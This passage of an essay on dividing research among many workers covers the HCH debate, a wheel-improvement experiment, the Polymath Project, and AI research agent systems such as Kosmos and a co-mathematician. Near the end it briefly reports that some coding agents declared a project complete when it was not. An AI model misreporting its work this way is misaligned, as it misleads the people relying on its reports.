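One commenter objected that large companies exist and make money, so dividing up work must often be effective. Wentworth agreed that 100 people get more done in a month than one person does, and that assembly lines divide work well. But he was asking whether a group can solve a problem without any member doing a large part of it. A company can succeed without doing this, because it can leave the difficult part with one engineer for a year. He added that a plan for aligning AI by splitting up problems would need to split almost every subproblem that came up, and that a single exception could ruin it. This demanding standard applies only if the plan has no other way to deal with the exception.

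The researcher Wei Dai, himself sceptical of HCH, questioned whether evidence about companies applies to it, because employees are expensive and have different interests. Economists explain organisational inefficiency largely by people wanting different things, so it might mostly disappear in a group of identical copies who share a goal. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who seemed sincerely to want the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

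Another commenter's pandemic anecdote supports Wentworth here. The commenter's housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that each person could do anything as long as they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, and the negotiating largely stopped. They had trusted each other all along but had lacked an easy way to find out how much risk one person's plans would impose on the others. Dai replied that a tree with unlimited free labour can find out such things even if it takes a lot of work. That may be true of an idealised tree, but not of any group that has to pay its workers.

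Rohin Shah's most convincing reply was that an AI team can use far more elaborate rules than any human organisation would bother to teach. If people need 100 hours to learn a good system for dividing up problems and writing notes, training a team of 1,000 takes 100,000 hours, whereas an AI model has to learn the system only once and can then be copied. Wentworth accepted this difference, but thought that anyone whose proposal depended on it should say so, and that people should test it on humans first. The relay wasn't such a test, because its players had little practice and made up their conventions as they went along.

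Shah also pointed out that amplification could approximate groups far larger than any organisation in history. If each worker asks two subquestions and the process repeats 100 times, the bottom of the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Such a group might have strategies that no company has. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that people can always speculate that a trend will reverse at some enormous size. Nobody has run an experiment anywhere near large enough to settle the disagreement.

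Wentworth also worried that false claims could spread through large trees, even ones full of well-meaning workers. If a worker far down sends up an exciting but false claim, others may pass it on because it is persuasive. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top will tend to be the ones that spread best, whether or not they are true. He was much more optimistic about groups that could run experiments, since a test can stop a false idea when an argument would not.

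### A wheel that improved without anyone understanding it

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues published an experiment in 2019 on a chain with such a test at every step. Ought's account of the relay cites it as related work. The experiment examined whether people can gradually perfect a tool without understanding why it works. Some anthropologists believe that traditional societies developed good bows and kayaks this way, while others give more credit to people's ability to reason about causes.

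The tool was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. It had four spokes with a sliding weight on each, and each weight could go in any of 12 positions, which makes 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Participants, students in Lille, France, chose the positions on a computer. An experimenter then set up the real wheel, released it and timed it.

The wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. But the wheel also starts faster if its centre of mass is above and slightly ahead of the axle, which requires moving some of the weights outwards. The fastest wheels balanced the two effects.

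Each chain had five people, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The participants never met, and part of each person's pay depended on how well the next person did. After their attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Random guessing would get about 3.3 right.

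In 14 chains of this kind, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. This cut the time the wheel took to cover a metre from about 29 seconds to 25, and the best possible wheel would have taken a little over 23. Participants' understanding did not improve. Their average test score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

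So a chain can improve a product without anyone in it understanding the product any better. The workers needed only a reliable measurement and two earlier examples to compare. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review of laboratory research on culture, reports that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough for improvements to accumulate. Improvements are also more likely to accumulate when people can teach each other or use language, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. The finding on partly connected groups gives some support for using a tree rather than a single chain, since separate branches can try different things before they share results.

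The relay's players had no such measurement. A slightly better wheel goes slightly faster, but Project Euler usually gives a nearly correct program the same result as a hopeless one. If the website had told the 41 players how far their count was from the correct one, they might have found the bug with very little understanding, by changing lines and watching the number.

### When people passed on theories

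Derex and colleagues then ran 14 more chains in which each person could also write a theory for the next, in up to 340 characters, which had to begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". One might expect this to help a lot, since a short-lived researcher would leave her successor this kind of note.

The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories. Most people had noticed one effect and stopped there. The length limit wasn't the obstacle, because a complete theory fits easily into 340 characters.

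Inherited theories did change what people tried. People who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Compared with people who inherited no theory, they did better on test questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. People who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern.

The likely reason is that they never saw the relevant evidence, since someone who builds only balanced wheels can't discover what an unbalanced one does. Derex and colleagues checked this with the people who had inherited no theory. Those who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so the result is only suggestive.

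The speeds don't support Goldhaber's summary of the study, which was that an inherited theory could undermine the next person's performance, because better understanding of one effect roughly made up for worse understanding of the other. Derex and colleagues warned that this balance might not hold for a problem with many dimensions. If 20 things affect a result and a note describes one of them, a successor who concentrates on that one may neglect the other 19.

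This complicates the relay's lesson about next steps. A clear instruction lets a player do something useful in ten minutes, but it also steers her away from other possibilities. The risk is smaller when the instruction is to write a test for prime numbers than when it is to keep the weights near the axle, which is correct advice and makes the wheel faster, but draws attention away from the other half of the answer. In exploratory research, a chain could reduce this risk by showing some workers only the data and not the current theory, but it would be slower because those workers would repeat many of their predecessors' mistakes.

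### Does understanding really stay flat?

Other researchers have disputed the wheel result. François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reported in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding increased along with the wheel's performance. They take this as evidence that people improve technology by reasoning about how it works as well as by copying. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), a third group that ran the experiment called the two earlier outcomes "fundamentally different".

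The original numbers don't rule out either. Derex and colleagues estimated, with a 95% interval, that understanding changed by between −0.34 and +0.25 points per generation. At the upper end, it would have risen by one point over four handovers, which would matter on a ten-question test. Understanding may also have grown in the chains that passed on theories. Their scores rose by an estimated 0.44 points per generation more than those in the other chains, and the interval for this difference narrowly excluded zero. But the chains that passed on theories also started lower, before anyone had inherited anything, so part of the rise may be chance.

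People in the experiment also knew more than their test scores suggest. The psychologist Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none, and that learners don't tinker at random. Derex and colleagues also noticed that most of the students avoided obviously bad wheels, and thought that good intuitions about where to look had sped up the improvement. In a later reply to critics, they said they had never claimed that reasoning plays no part, only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. One clear case is enough to support that claim, and Osiurak's result doesn't refute it.

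For factored cognition, the more serious limitation is that someone else had chosen what the participants could change. They had four sliders and one number to maximise. The wheel rolled on its thin axle. By the standard formula for a rolling body, doubling the axle's thickness would have made the wheel accelerate almost four times as fast and roughly halved its time, a much larger gain than any chain achieved in 25 attempts. A participant who understood the wheel might have thought of this change, but no chain could have reached it by copying the faster of two wheels, because there was no slider for the axle.

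## The Polymath Project: a theorem worked out in blog comments

The relay players and the wheel builders worked on problems that somebody else had set up for them. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, offered a research problem to anyone willing to comment on his blog. Large groups had shared out mathematical work before, for instance by lending their computers to the search for new prime numbers. Gowers wanted to try a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", a phrase that the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quoted in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

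Gowers asked people to post ideas as they had them, and not to write anything that required going away to calculate on paper. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, found from the blog's records that in practice this was more a guiding principle than a rule. Participants had a starting point in Gowers's opening post, which contained 38 observations about the problem, according to Nielsen, in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*.

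Gowers and Nielsen counted 800 substantive comments, containing 170,000 words, from more than two dozen people (reported in MAA, 2009). The comments averaged about 210 words, or a paragraph or two. Less than six weeks after the project began, Gowers announced that it had probably succeeded.

### The theorem on a noughts-and-crosses board

The problem concerned the density Hales-Jewett theorem. The Big Questions' *Blogging, Tic Tac Toe and the Future of Math* (2010) explains it by blacking out squares on a noughts-and-crosses board. Each square is labelled by its column and row, from 11 to 33. The lines that count are the three rows, the three columns and the diagonal 11, 22, 33, but not the other diagonal. Blacking out 11, 22 and 33 blocks every line and leaves six squares open. Six is the most that can stay open with every line blocked, because each of the three rows needs a black square.

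In n dimensions, a square is a string of n digits, each of them 1, 2 or 3. A line comes from a template such as 1∗2∗, in which the asterisks all stand for the same digit, so this template gives the line 1121, 1222, 1323. In three dimensions, at most 18 of the 27 squares can stay open without leaving a whole line open. In four dimensions the maximum is 52 of 81, and in five it is 150 of 243, or about 62%.

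The theorem states that this percentage approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. For any positive fraction δ, however small, any set containing at least that fraction of the squares includes a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. The same is true if each digit can take k values instead of three.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a proof that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. He began with k = 3 and one particular approach, and would have counted a good explanation of why that approach couldn't work as a success. According to the Polymath Wiki, where participants collected their results, the aim fairly soon became to find any combinatorial proof. The group could make this modest change easily because everyone could see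 the original question and nobody had to send a revised one back up a tree of subquestions.

The participants published the result under the pseudonym Polymath. Their paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), proved the theorem for every k and gave the first explicit bound on how many dimensions are enough. The group had expected the step from k = 3 to larger values to be difficult, as it had been in all four earlier proofs of a related theorem. It turned out to be straightforward, and they admitted that they didn't fully understand why.

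### How a way of weighting points became a tool

The development of one idea in that proof, equal-slices measure, is well documented. It addresses a difficulty with counting lines. A natural strategy is to prove that any large set contains a fixed share of all the lines, instead of just one, but that claim is false under ordinary counting.

Suppose the board has 1,200 dimensions. A random point has about 400 each of 1s, 2s and 3s. The template of a random line has about 300 of each digit and 300 asterisks, so each point on the line has about 600 of one digit and 300 of each of the others. The points in which the three digits appear almost equally often therefore make up nearly the whole board but contain almost none of the lines.

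Equal-slices measure gives lopsided points more weight. It groups points into slices by how many 1s, 2s and 3s they have, and gives every slice the same total weight, however few points it contains. The noughts-and-crosses board has six slices. Three contain one square each (11, 22 and 33), and the other three contain the pairs 12 and 21, 13 and 31, and 23 and 32. So 11 has a weight of 1/6, while 12 has a weight of 1/12. The six squares left open in the earlier example make up two-thirds of the board by ordinary counting, but half of it by equal-slices measure.

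The idea was already present in a standard proof of Sperner's theorem, which covers the case k = 2. In this case, each string describes a set, and a line is a pair of sets with one inside the other. Adding n objects one at a time in a random order, starting from the empty set, produces n + 1 sets, each inside the next. If one of these sets is picked at random, and the chance that it belongs to a given collection is greater than 1/(n + 1), then at least one order must produce two members of the collection, and those two form a line.

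This procedure is equally likely to produce a set of any size, so the proof uses equal-slices measure without naming it. The participants had to notice this, name the measure and extend it to three digits. The Polymath Wiki's *Equal-slices measure* (2009) doesn't record who first suggested the measure or who named it, so it is better evidence of how the group developed the idea than of how the idea began.

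They first needed to know that an answer to the new question would also answer the old one. Suppose a set has density δ by ordinary counting. Fixing most of the digits at random and letting a few vary gives a much smaller board inside the large one. These small boards cover the typical points of the large board about evenly, so on average the set takes up about the same share of a small board as of the large one. The set must therefore take up a reasonable share of at least one small board by the new weighting too, and any line found there is also a line in the large board. The page adds that the averaging works with any weighting on the small board, a more general view that its writer credits to "Terry", presumably the mathematician Terence Tao.

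Another contribution was a second definition, in which three probabilities p, q and r that add up to 1 are picked at random, and each digit of the string is then chosen with those probabilities. The writer of this part believed that it gave the same weights but didn't feel like doing "a huge calculation", and left a note that someone should tidy it up. A participant signing as Ryan, presumably the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell, then confirmed it by naming the standard integral. For two-digit strings, the average of p² is 1/6 and the average of pq is 1/12, which match the weights of 11 and 12.

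A worker with only ten minutes could have done this last piece. She would have needed the formula and some calculus, but she wouldn't have needed to know the theorem or why anyone cared about the weights. Someone else had already seen that a second definition might be useful.

The page's third definition shows how the new measure let people build a line from a random string. They could put the n positions of a string in random order, cut the sequence in two places, and write 1 in the positions before the first cut, 3 in those between the cuts and 2 in those after the second. The result is a random string z with the equal-slices weights. Changing all its 3s to 1s gives a second string, and changing them all to 2s gives a third. The three strings form a line unless z has no 3s.

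Suppose a set A contains no complete line, and has density δ both on the whole board and among the strings that have only 1s and 2s. (The full proof has to do some work to arrange this.) For a given order, the two cuts are almost independent, so the chance that the second and third strings are both in A, and are different, comes to at least

δ² − 2/(n + 2)

Whenever this happens, z can't be in A, because it would complete a line. So A must avoid a whole region of the board. With δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that region has at least 0.8% of the total weight. A therefore lies in the remaining 99.2% or less, where its density is at least about 10.08% instead of 10%.

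That gain is small, but the participants could show that the remaining region breaks up into smaller boards, and that A must have the higher density on at least one of them. They could then repeat the argument there. Density can't rise above 100%, so the process has to stop, which can only happen if A contains a line. This technique, called a density-increment argument, was decades old, but applying it to this problem required a way to count lines that didn't fail.

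At one point the wiki page stated that nobody had checked whether a set with positive equal-slices density must contain a positive share of the lines. The participants later proved that it must. The finished proof relies on this stronger result for k − 1 to prove the theorem for k, as *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) sets out.

The measure also raised new questions. For k = 2, a set without lines can weigh no more than one full slice. Participants called the corresponding guess for k = 3 the "hyper-optimistic conjecture", and it led them to a further problem about triangular grids. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath, 2010) showed that the pattern fails for higher values of k.

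This is a real but modest case of concept invention. The group took a device hidden in an old proof, turned it into a measure with a name and several definitions, and used it to state a result that was false in the earlier terms. The measure helped people find a proof, but the theorem didn't strictly need it. Other mathematicians later removed it in *A simple proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012), which follows the group's argument but uses ordinary counting throughout. Someone who learned the theorem from that paper might never guess that the measure had been important.

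### Keeping a thousand comments readable

Gowers and Nielsen wrote in *Nature* that the blogs and wiki served as a collective short-term working memory (reproduced in Open Access News, *More on the Polymath project*, 2009). But a blog arranges comments by date rather than subject, and people were soon adding more than twenty a day.

At first, Tao wanted to collect as many ideas as possible in one enormous thread and sort them later. Within days, participants were picking out separate lines of discussion and Gowers was titling his comments. After a poll, Gowers divided the work between several threads on his blog and Tao's. Each comment had a number, and each new thread started at a new multiple of 100, so no two comments shared a number. Comments 300 to 399 were about one proposed method of proof, and 700 to 799 were about small boards. Comment numbers worked much like pointers in Ought's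 design.

From the comments numbered in the 800s onwards, Gowers also let people attach replies directly to a comment. This made it easier to see which comments had attracted attention. Participants wrote long summaries of whole discussions and shorter ones of a few related ideas. On later projects it became customary to start a new thread after about 100 comments and include some summaries of the old one, as Tao explained to newcomers on The polymath blog (2011).

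The wiki opened on 12 February, less than two weeks after the mathematical discussion began. Nielsen reported that it had about 59 pages by late March. Its main page listed attempted proofs with labels such as "ultimately didn't work" and "seems to be OK but more checking needed". These labels partly served as an edit history, because a newcomer could learn from them that an approach had failed without reading hundreds of comments. Barany thought the wiki was mainly a store of background material, and that participants could have used it more in the research itself.

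All this took a great deal of effort, and it also influenced the mathematics, because ideas that someone could explain in a comment had an advantage over ideas that were hard to put into words. Barany found that work on numerical bounds fitted easily into tables, while other approaches risked faltering because contributors couldn't explain or understand them well enough. Factored cognition has the same problem with half-formed intuitions, and here it arose even among experts who could ask each other what they meant.

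### Regulars and latecomers

In the first week, about 14 people wrote nearly 300 comments, so someone who arrived a week late had roughly 60,000 words to read. Nielsen's *update on the polymath project* contrasts this with Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the public over the internet. People could join that game at any stage because the next move depended only on the current position. They also had a public tree of analysis, which the player Irina Krush maintained for much of the game. Nielsen hoped that the Polymath Project would develop similar points of entry.

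A chess position is the kind of compact state that the commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought was rare in research. The participants in Gowers's project had no equivalent. A newcomer can learn where the project stands from a list of proved results, but not which results look promising or why people stopped working on something. Reading all 170,000 words would take more than eleven hours at 250 words a minute, which is faster than anyone reads new mathematics.

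Gowers concluded that the project had not been "genuinely massive". He had hoped that many people could make small contributions, but in a passage Nielsen quoted, he wrote that he hadn't properly considered that even a small contribution seemed to require an understanding of the big picture. This is strong evidence against a simple form of factored cognition, since it comes from the person who most wanted small contributions to work. But it covers only one problem. Gowers had deliberately chosen one that didn't split up easily, and nobody was trying to write self-contained questions for people who knew nothing about it.

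Participation was also uneven. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* called it something of a disappointment that just six people, all professional mathematicians, were central to the work. Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur analysed the comments in *The polymath project* (2011) and found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something influential. They also concluded that leadership was important to the project's success, and suggested ways to make it easier for newcomers to take part.

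These findings are consistent if the regulars supplied continuity and the others supplied occasional useful ideas. Gowers and Tao read and commented throughout, and Barany judged that their assessments strongly influenced which ideas the group pursued. One participant complained cheerfully that it was "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses". So at least two people could notice when a remark in one thread mattered in another, which no worker in Ought's design can do.

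The comments were short, but the people writing them could keep working on the problem between comments. On 24 February Gowers posted "Got it!" and promised the details in an hour, after he had given a lecture, so he was keeping the argument in his head until then. Anyone who posted a paragraph might have been drawing on weeks of thought about the problem and years of training. The comments show that experts can pass unfinished ideas to each other in writing and build on them quickly. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if each comment came from a different expert who had read only a page or two.

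Nobody measured how much the group gained over one person working alone. Gowers thought the gain was large, and said in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* that it felt like "the difference between driving a car and pushing it".

### Why later projects stalled

The method did not spread as its supporters had hoped. Gowers started a second project, about infinite-dimensional spaces, on 17 February 2009, while the first was still running. The second project lost momentum, and according to the Polymath Wiki there were attempts to relaunch it in June 2010. In July 2009, a much smaller project on a single problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad produced five proofs. The Olympiad problem had a known solution and needed little background, so newcomers had far less to catch up on.

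Tao wrote on The polymath blog in 2009 that one lesson so far was that engaged leadership was important. Barany found that later projects succeeded or failed depending on whether they could keep enough managers and contributors involved. Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that the first project had been "a bit of a perfect storm", when people were experimenting with new ways to work together online.

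Gowers gave another reason in February 2011, when he returned to a project on sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. He wrote in *Can Bourgain's argument be usefully modified?* (2011) that he felt slightly guilty about having worked on the problem privately, but that the kind of thinking he was doing had felt easier alone. He had planned to go public when he made a recognisable advance, but posted without one because his thoughts had raised questions that others might like to consider. If the founder of the method found early exploration easier alone, writing down every step may make that exploration harder as well as slower.

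A later Polymath project that did well had an unusually clear measure of progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Tao led the project, which reduced this number to 4,680 within months, and to 246 the following year using a new method from James Maynard. Participants could work on separate parts of Zhang's argument and see at once whether a change had lowered the number, much as the students in Lille could see whether a change had improved their wheel.

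Even a stalled project can produce useful work. In 2010 another Polymath group worked on a problem of Paul Erdős about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. They didn't solve it, but they reduced it to a question about a more manageable kind of sequence. Five years later Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, suggested that Tao's recent work might be connected to the problem. Tao at first thought the resemblance was superficial, but he then found that it wasn't and used the group's reduction to solve the problem. The reduction had been public the whole time, but Stroinski had to know about both pieces of work to notice the possible connection.

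## AI research systems that share a persistent record

Someone who joined the first Polymath project late would have needed more than eleven hours to read all the comments. An AI model can read that much in minutes, but the amount of text it can take in at once, called its context, is limited. Context is measured in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, so the project's 170,000 words come to roughly 227,000 tokens. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, puts the context of current models at 200,000 tokens, or perhaps a million for the most advanced. Thirty academic papers, at his estimate of about 10,000 tokens each, would also exceed the smaller context.

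One way around this limit is to divide the work among many agents and give them a shared record that outlasts each of them. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, until it finishes a task.

### Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system of the same name that the company Edison Scientific built to make discoveries from data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours without further help. In each cycle, it starts up to ten agents and gives each a single task. Data analysis agents write and run code on the dataset, while literature search agents read papers. When they finish, the system adds summaries of their results to a structured record called a world model, which it queries to propose tasks for the next cycle. Once it determines that the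 objective is complete, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the code.

An average run uses 166 data analysis agents, which write 42,000 lines of code (about 250 each), and 36 literature search agents, which read 1,500 papers (about 42 each). By Waites's estimate, 1,500 papers would fill a 200,000-token context 75 times, so no agent can hold everything the others have read. The step that plans the next cycle has the widest view, but it works from summaries. Mitchener and colleagues tested runs of up to 20 cycles. If 20 cycles take the full 12 hours, each lasts 36 minutes on average, so a typical agent can't run longer than that. This is not much more time than Ought's workers had, but a person reading 42 papers at 15 minutes each would need about ten hours.

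One run concerned neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early. The scientists wanted to know why these neurons are more vulnerable in old age than similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex. They supplied measurements of gene activity in mice aged 6 to 28 months. An analysis of the older mice showed that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons. A literature search then showed that this gene encodes a flippase, a protein that moves certain fat molecules to the inner side of a cell's membrane.

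Further analysis showed that the gene's activity in the vulnerable neurons declined with age. Kosmos tested whether other flippases might have made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too. This negative result led to the main idea, which was that with fewer flippases, more of a molecule called phosphatidylserine should end up on the outside of the neuron, where it is a known signal for the brain's immune cells to eat the cell. In the next analysis, Kosmos found that the immune cells' genes for responding to this signal had become more active.

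The question about the other flippases is a good example of a self-contained piece, because an agent can answer it from the data without knowing anything about Alzheimer's disease. But the planning step had to connect the answer with a fact about cell membranes, much as Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. The result is a new hypothesis made from existing concepts. The scientists found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human brains. All of this evidence concerns gene activity, so it fits the explanation but doesn't show that immune cells remove the neurons.

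Another run came closer to a new method. The scientists had measured proteins in neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease and ordered the samples by how much of the protein tau had built up. Kosmos first compared early samples with late ones and found a decline in proteins that surround and support cells. To estimate when the decline began, it then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint instead of one line. The breakpoint came slightly after the stage at which neurons test positive for tau, which suggests that the decline follows the build-up.

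Fitting lines with a breakpoint is a standard technique, but Mitchener and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it to date events along a cell's timeline. Asking when proteins started to differ, instead of which ones differ, is a useful reframing. The scientists deserve part of the credit for it, because they had already asked for "a sequence of events" in the research objective.

Scientists steer Kosmos by choosing the data and wording the objective, and they can't intervene between cycles. Small changes in wording can send a run in a different direction. For a run on solar cells, scientists rather than the shared record passed on a lesson from an earlier run. They warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure of performance and told it to use the figures in a summary table instead.

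### How accurate were the reports?

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied by type of statement. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | What the scientist did |
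| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | Analysed the data independently |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | Looked for support in published papers |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | Judged whether the statement was a reasonable inference from the report |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The test was also lenient, because the scientists had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct, so an interpretation could pass even if it rested on a faulty analysis. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does worse at interpretation because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This matters a lot in open-ended research, where the interpretation of one result largely determines the next question.

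The Kosmos paper estimates that a run does about 700 hours of expert work, or 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each analysis. It also reports a higher estimate from seven academic groups that had worked with Kosmos, which put the findings of a 20-cycle run at 6.1 months of work on average. Neither figure shows that an expert would have chosen to do the same work.

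The groups also reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20. If later agents had spent most of their effort catching up, the number of findings should have levelled off. But the estimated research time only doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, while the number of cycles quadrupled.

These figures don't measure how much the shared record contributed. That would have required an ablation, which compares the system with and without the world model. Mitchener and colleagues instead compare Kosmos with their earlier system, Robin, whose agents shared less information and wrote about a tenth as much code. But Robin also differed in other ways, such as its focus on developing treatments, so the comparison can't isolate the record's effect.

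### The AI co-mathematician

Google's AI co-mathematician gives people much more control. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI co-mathematician* as a workspace in which a mathematician directs a hierarchy of agents. The mathematician talks to a project coordinator, which assigns goals to workstream coordinators. These coordinators create agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents write to a shared file system and message each other. A workstream coordinator starts with the approved research question, one goal and any special instructions, and decides for itself what to do next.

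Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. In their variant, the sofa must be able to turn both left and right, and the user wants to prove an upper limit on its area. The project coordinator first asks whether the user wants to show that the best known sofa is optimal or would accept any new limit. It then writes a research question and a list of goals, which the user rewords and then approves.

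One workstream reads earlier proofs about sofas. Another works out a method for a computer search, has an agent prove that the method would give a valid limit, and has a second agent write the code. A third workstream then finds this code in the shared files and uses it to run the search.

Suppose there are too many cases to search. The coding agent can't mark its work finished, because the rules require the tests to pass and a reviewer agent to accept the code. The failed attempt stays in the files, where the project coordinator reads it and asks the user for "a mathematical intuition for a better pruning strategy", meaning a way to rule out many cases at once. The user suggests one and asks for new workstreams to look for other ways to limit the area. In a strict factored system, nobody could do this, because it requires understanding both the problem and why the search failed.

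Every workstream ends with a written report, with margin notes showing where particular claims came from. Several reviewer agents must approve the report. Unlike Ought's workers, these reviewers stay on between drafts, so they can check whether a revision has dealt with an earlier objection. If the coordinator can't satisfy them, it can mark the work as unfinished and escalate the problem.

### A failed proof that someone could use

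Marc Lackenby, one of the first mathematicians to use the system, gave it a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions about groups. A mathematician can specify a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. Such a list is a "just finite presentation" if the group is finite but removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The problem is whether every finite group has such a presentation.

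For example, the relation a² = 1 specifies a group with two elements, and removing it makes the group infinite, so this one-relation list is just finite. Adding a⁴ = 1 leaves the group unchanged, but the longer list isn't just finite, because removing either relation leaves a finite group. A presentation that isn't just finite therefore doesn't settle the question, because the same group may have another that is.

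The system started one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. A coordinator found presentations that weren't "just finite", recognised that they didn't disprove the claim, and planned to finish with a sharper conjecture. A reviewer agent then noticed a method that might prove the original claim, and the coordinator changed direction. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof.

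This is good evidence for keeping failed attempts. A record that contained only "no proof found" would have been useless to Lackenby. But he needed years of training to recognise that the failed proof was useful, and he thought the system worked best for someone who already knew the area.

Two other mathematicians reported more mixed results. Gergely Bérczi gave the system several conjectures about a sequence of coefficients and a note on known methods and earlier work with another AI system. The system found that one conjecture was false in the first two cases, restated it without them, and produced claimed proofs of two conjectures, which were still under review when Zheng and colleagues wrote. Semon Rezchikov got a lemma that essentially answered his technical question. On another idea, the main benefit was quickly reaching a dead end that he said he could easily have spent a week on.

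These accounts show that agents can contribute to real research when an expert helps choose the question and judge the answers. They don't show how often this happens, because Zheng and colleagues selected successful cases and acknowledge that other users found the system less useful.

### What the FrontierMath score measures

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains problems meant to resemble short research projects. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by a mathematician who contributed problems, describes them as the sort one might give a collaborator or a very gifted graduate student. Epoch tested the AI co-mathematician on the original set without letting the system's developers see the problems. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19%.

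Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to parallel workstreams, mandatory review and the system's tools. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared files either. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch's standard test sets a limit. Some or all of the gain might have come from the additional computation.

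The score was a record when Zheng and colleagues published it in May 2026. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no system Epoch had tested before could solve, but failed on two that at least one other system had solved. So its way of dividing up the work isn't necessary for every problem of this kind.

The benchmark also leaves much of the workspace's purpose untested. Each problem has a fixed question and a definite answer. Zheng and colleagues switched off the opening conversation about what to investigate and replaced the list of goals with "solve the problem". A high score is therefore evidence of problem-solving but provides little evidence about reframing, which involved both the agents and the mathematician in Lackenby's and Bérczi's work.

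### Progress files and version-control logs

Software developers have used persistent records for longer, and the results are easier to see in their work. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a way to continue a programming project over many sessions. (A harness is the software around a model, including its tools and the rules for managing its context.) The first agent turns a request into a set of files for later agents. According to the conference site AI Engineer, these include a list of features, a progress file, and flags that record which features pass their tests. The project also has a Git repository, which keeps a history of every saved version of the code.

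Agents without such files tend to fail in predictable ways. An outside summary of the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving half-finished code with no explanation. Others saw how much their predecessors had done and declared the project complete. Ought's relay players could also make the first mistake, but the second was less likely because they could check on Project Euler whether they had finished.

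Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, used this approach for a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. He wanted a new version that would also calculate how its predictions change when its inputs change. Specialists had spent months or years on similar programs. Mishra-Sharma was not a specialist and mostly checked on the work from his phone.

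Mishra-Sharma had the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, keep a progress file and save its code after every meaningful piece of work. A good entry in such a file records both that an approach failed and why. In his example, a solver called Tsit5 didn't work because the equations were "too stiff", so the agent switched to Kvaerno5. Stiff equations combine fast and slow changes, which can force a simple solver to take tiny steps. A successor who reads this entry will know to avoid other simple solvers too, whereas "Tsit5 failed" would rule out only one. Mishra-Sharma warns that agents will repeat the same dead ends if nobody records them.

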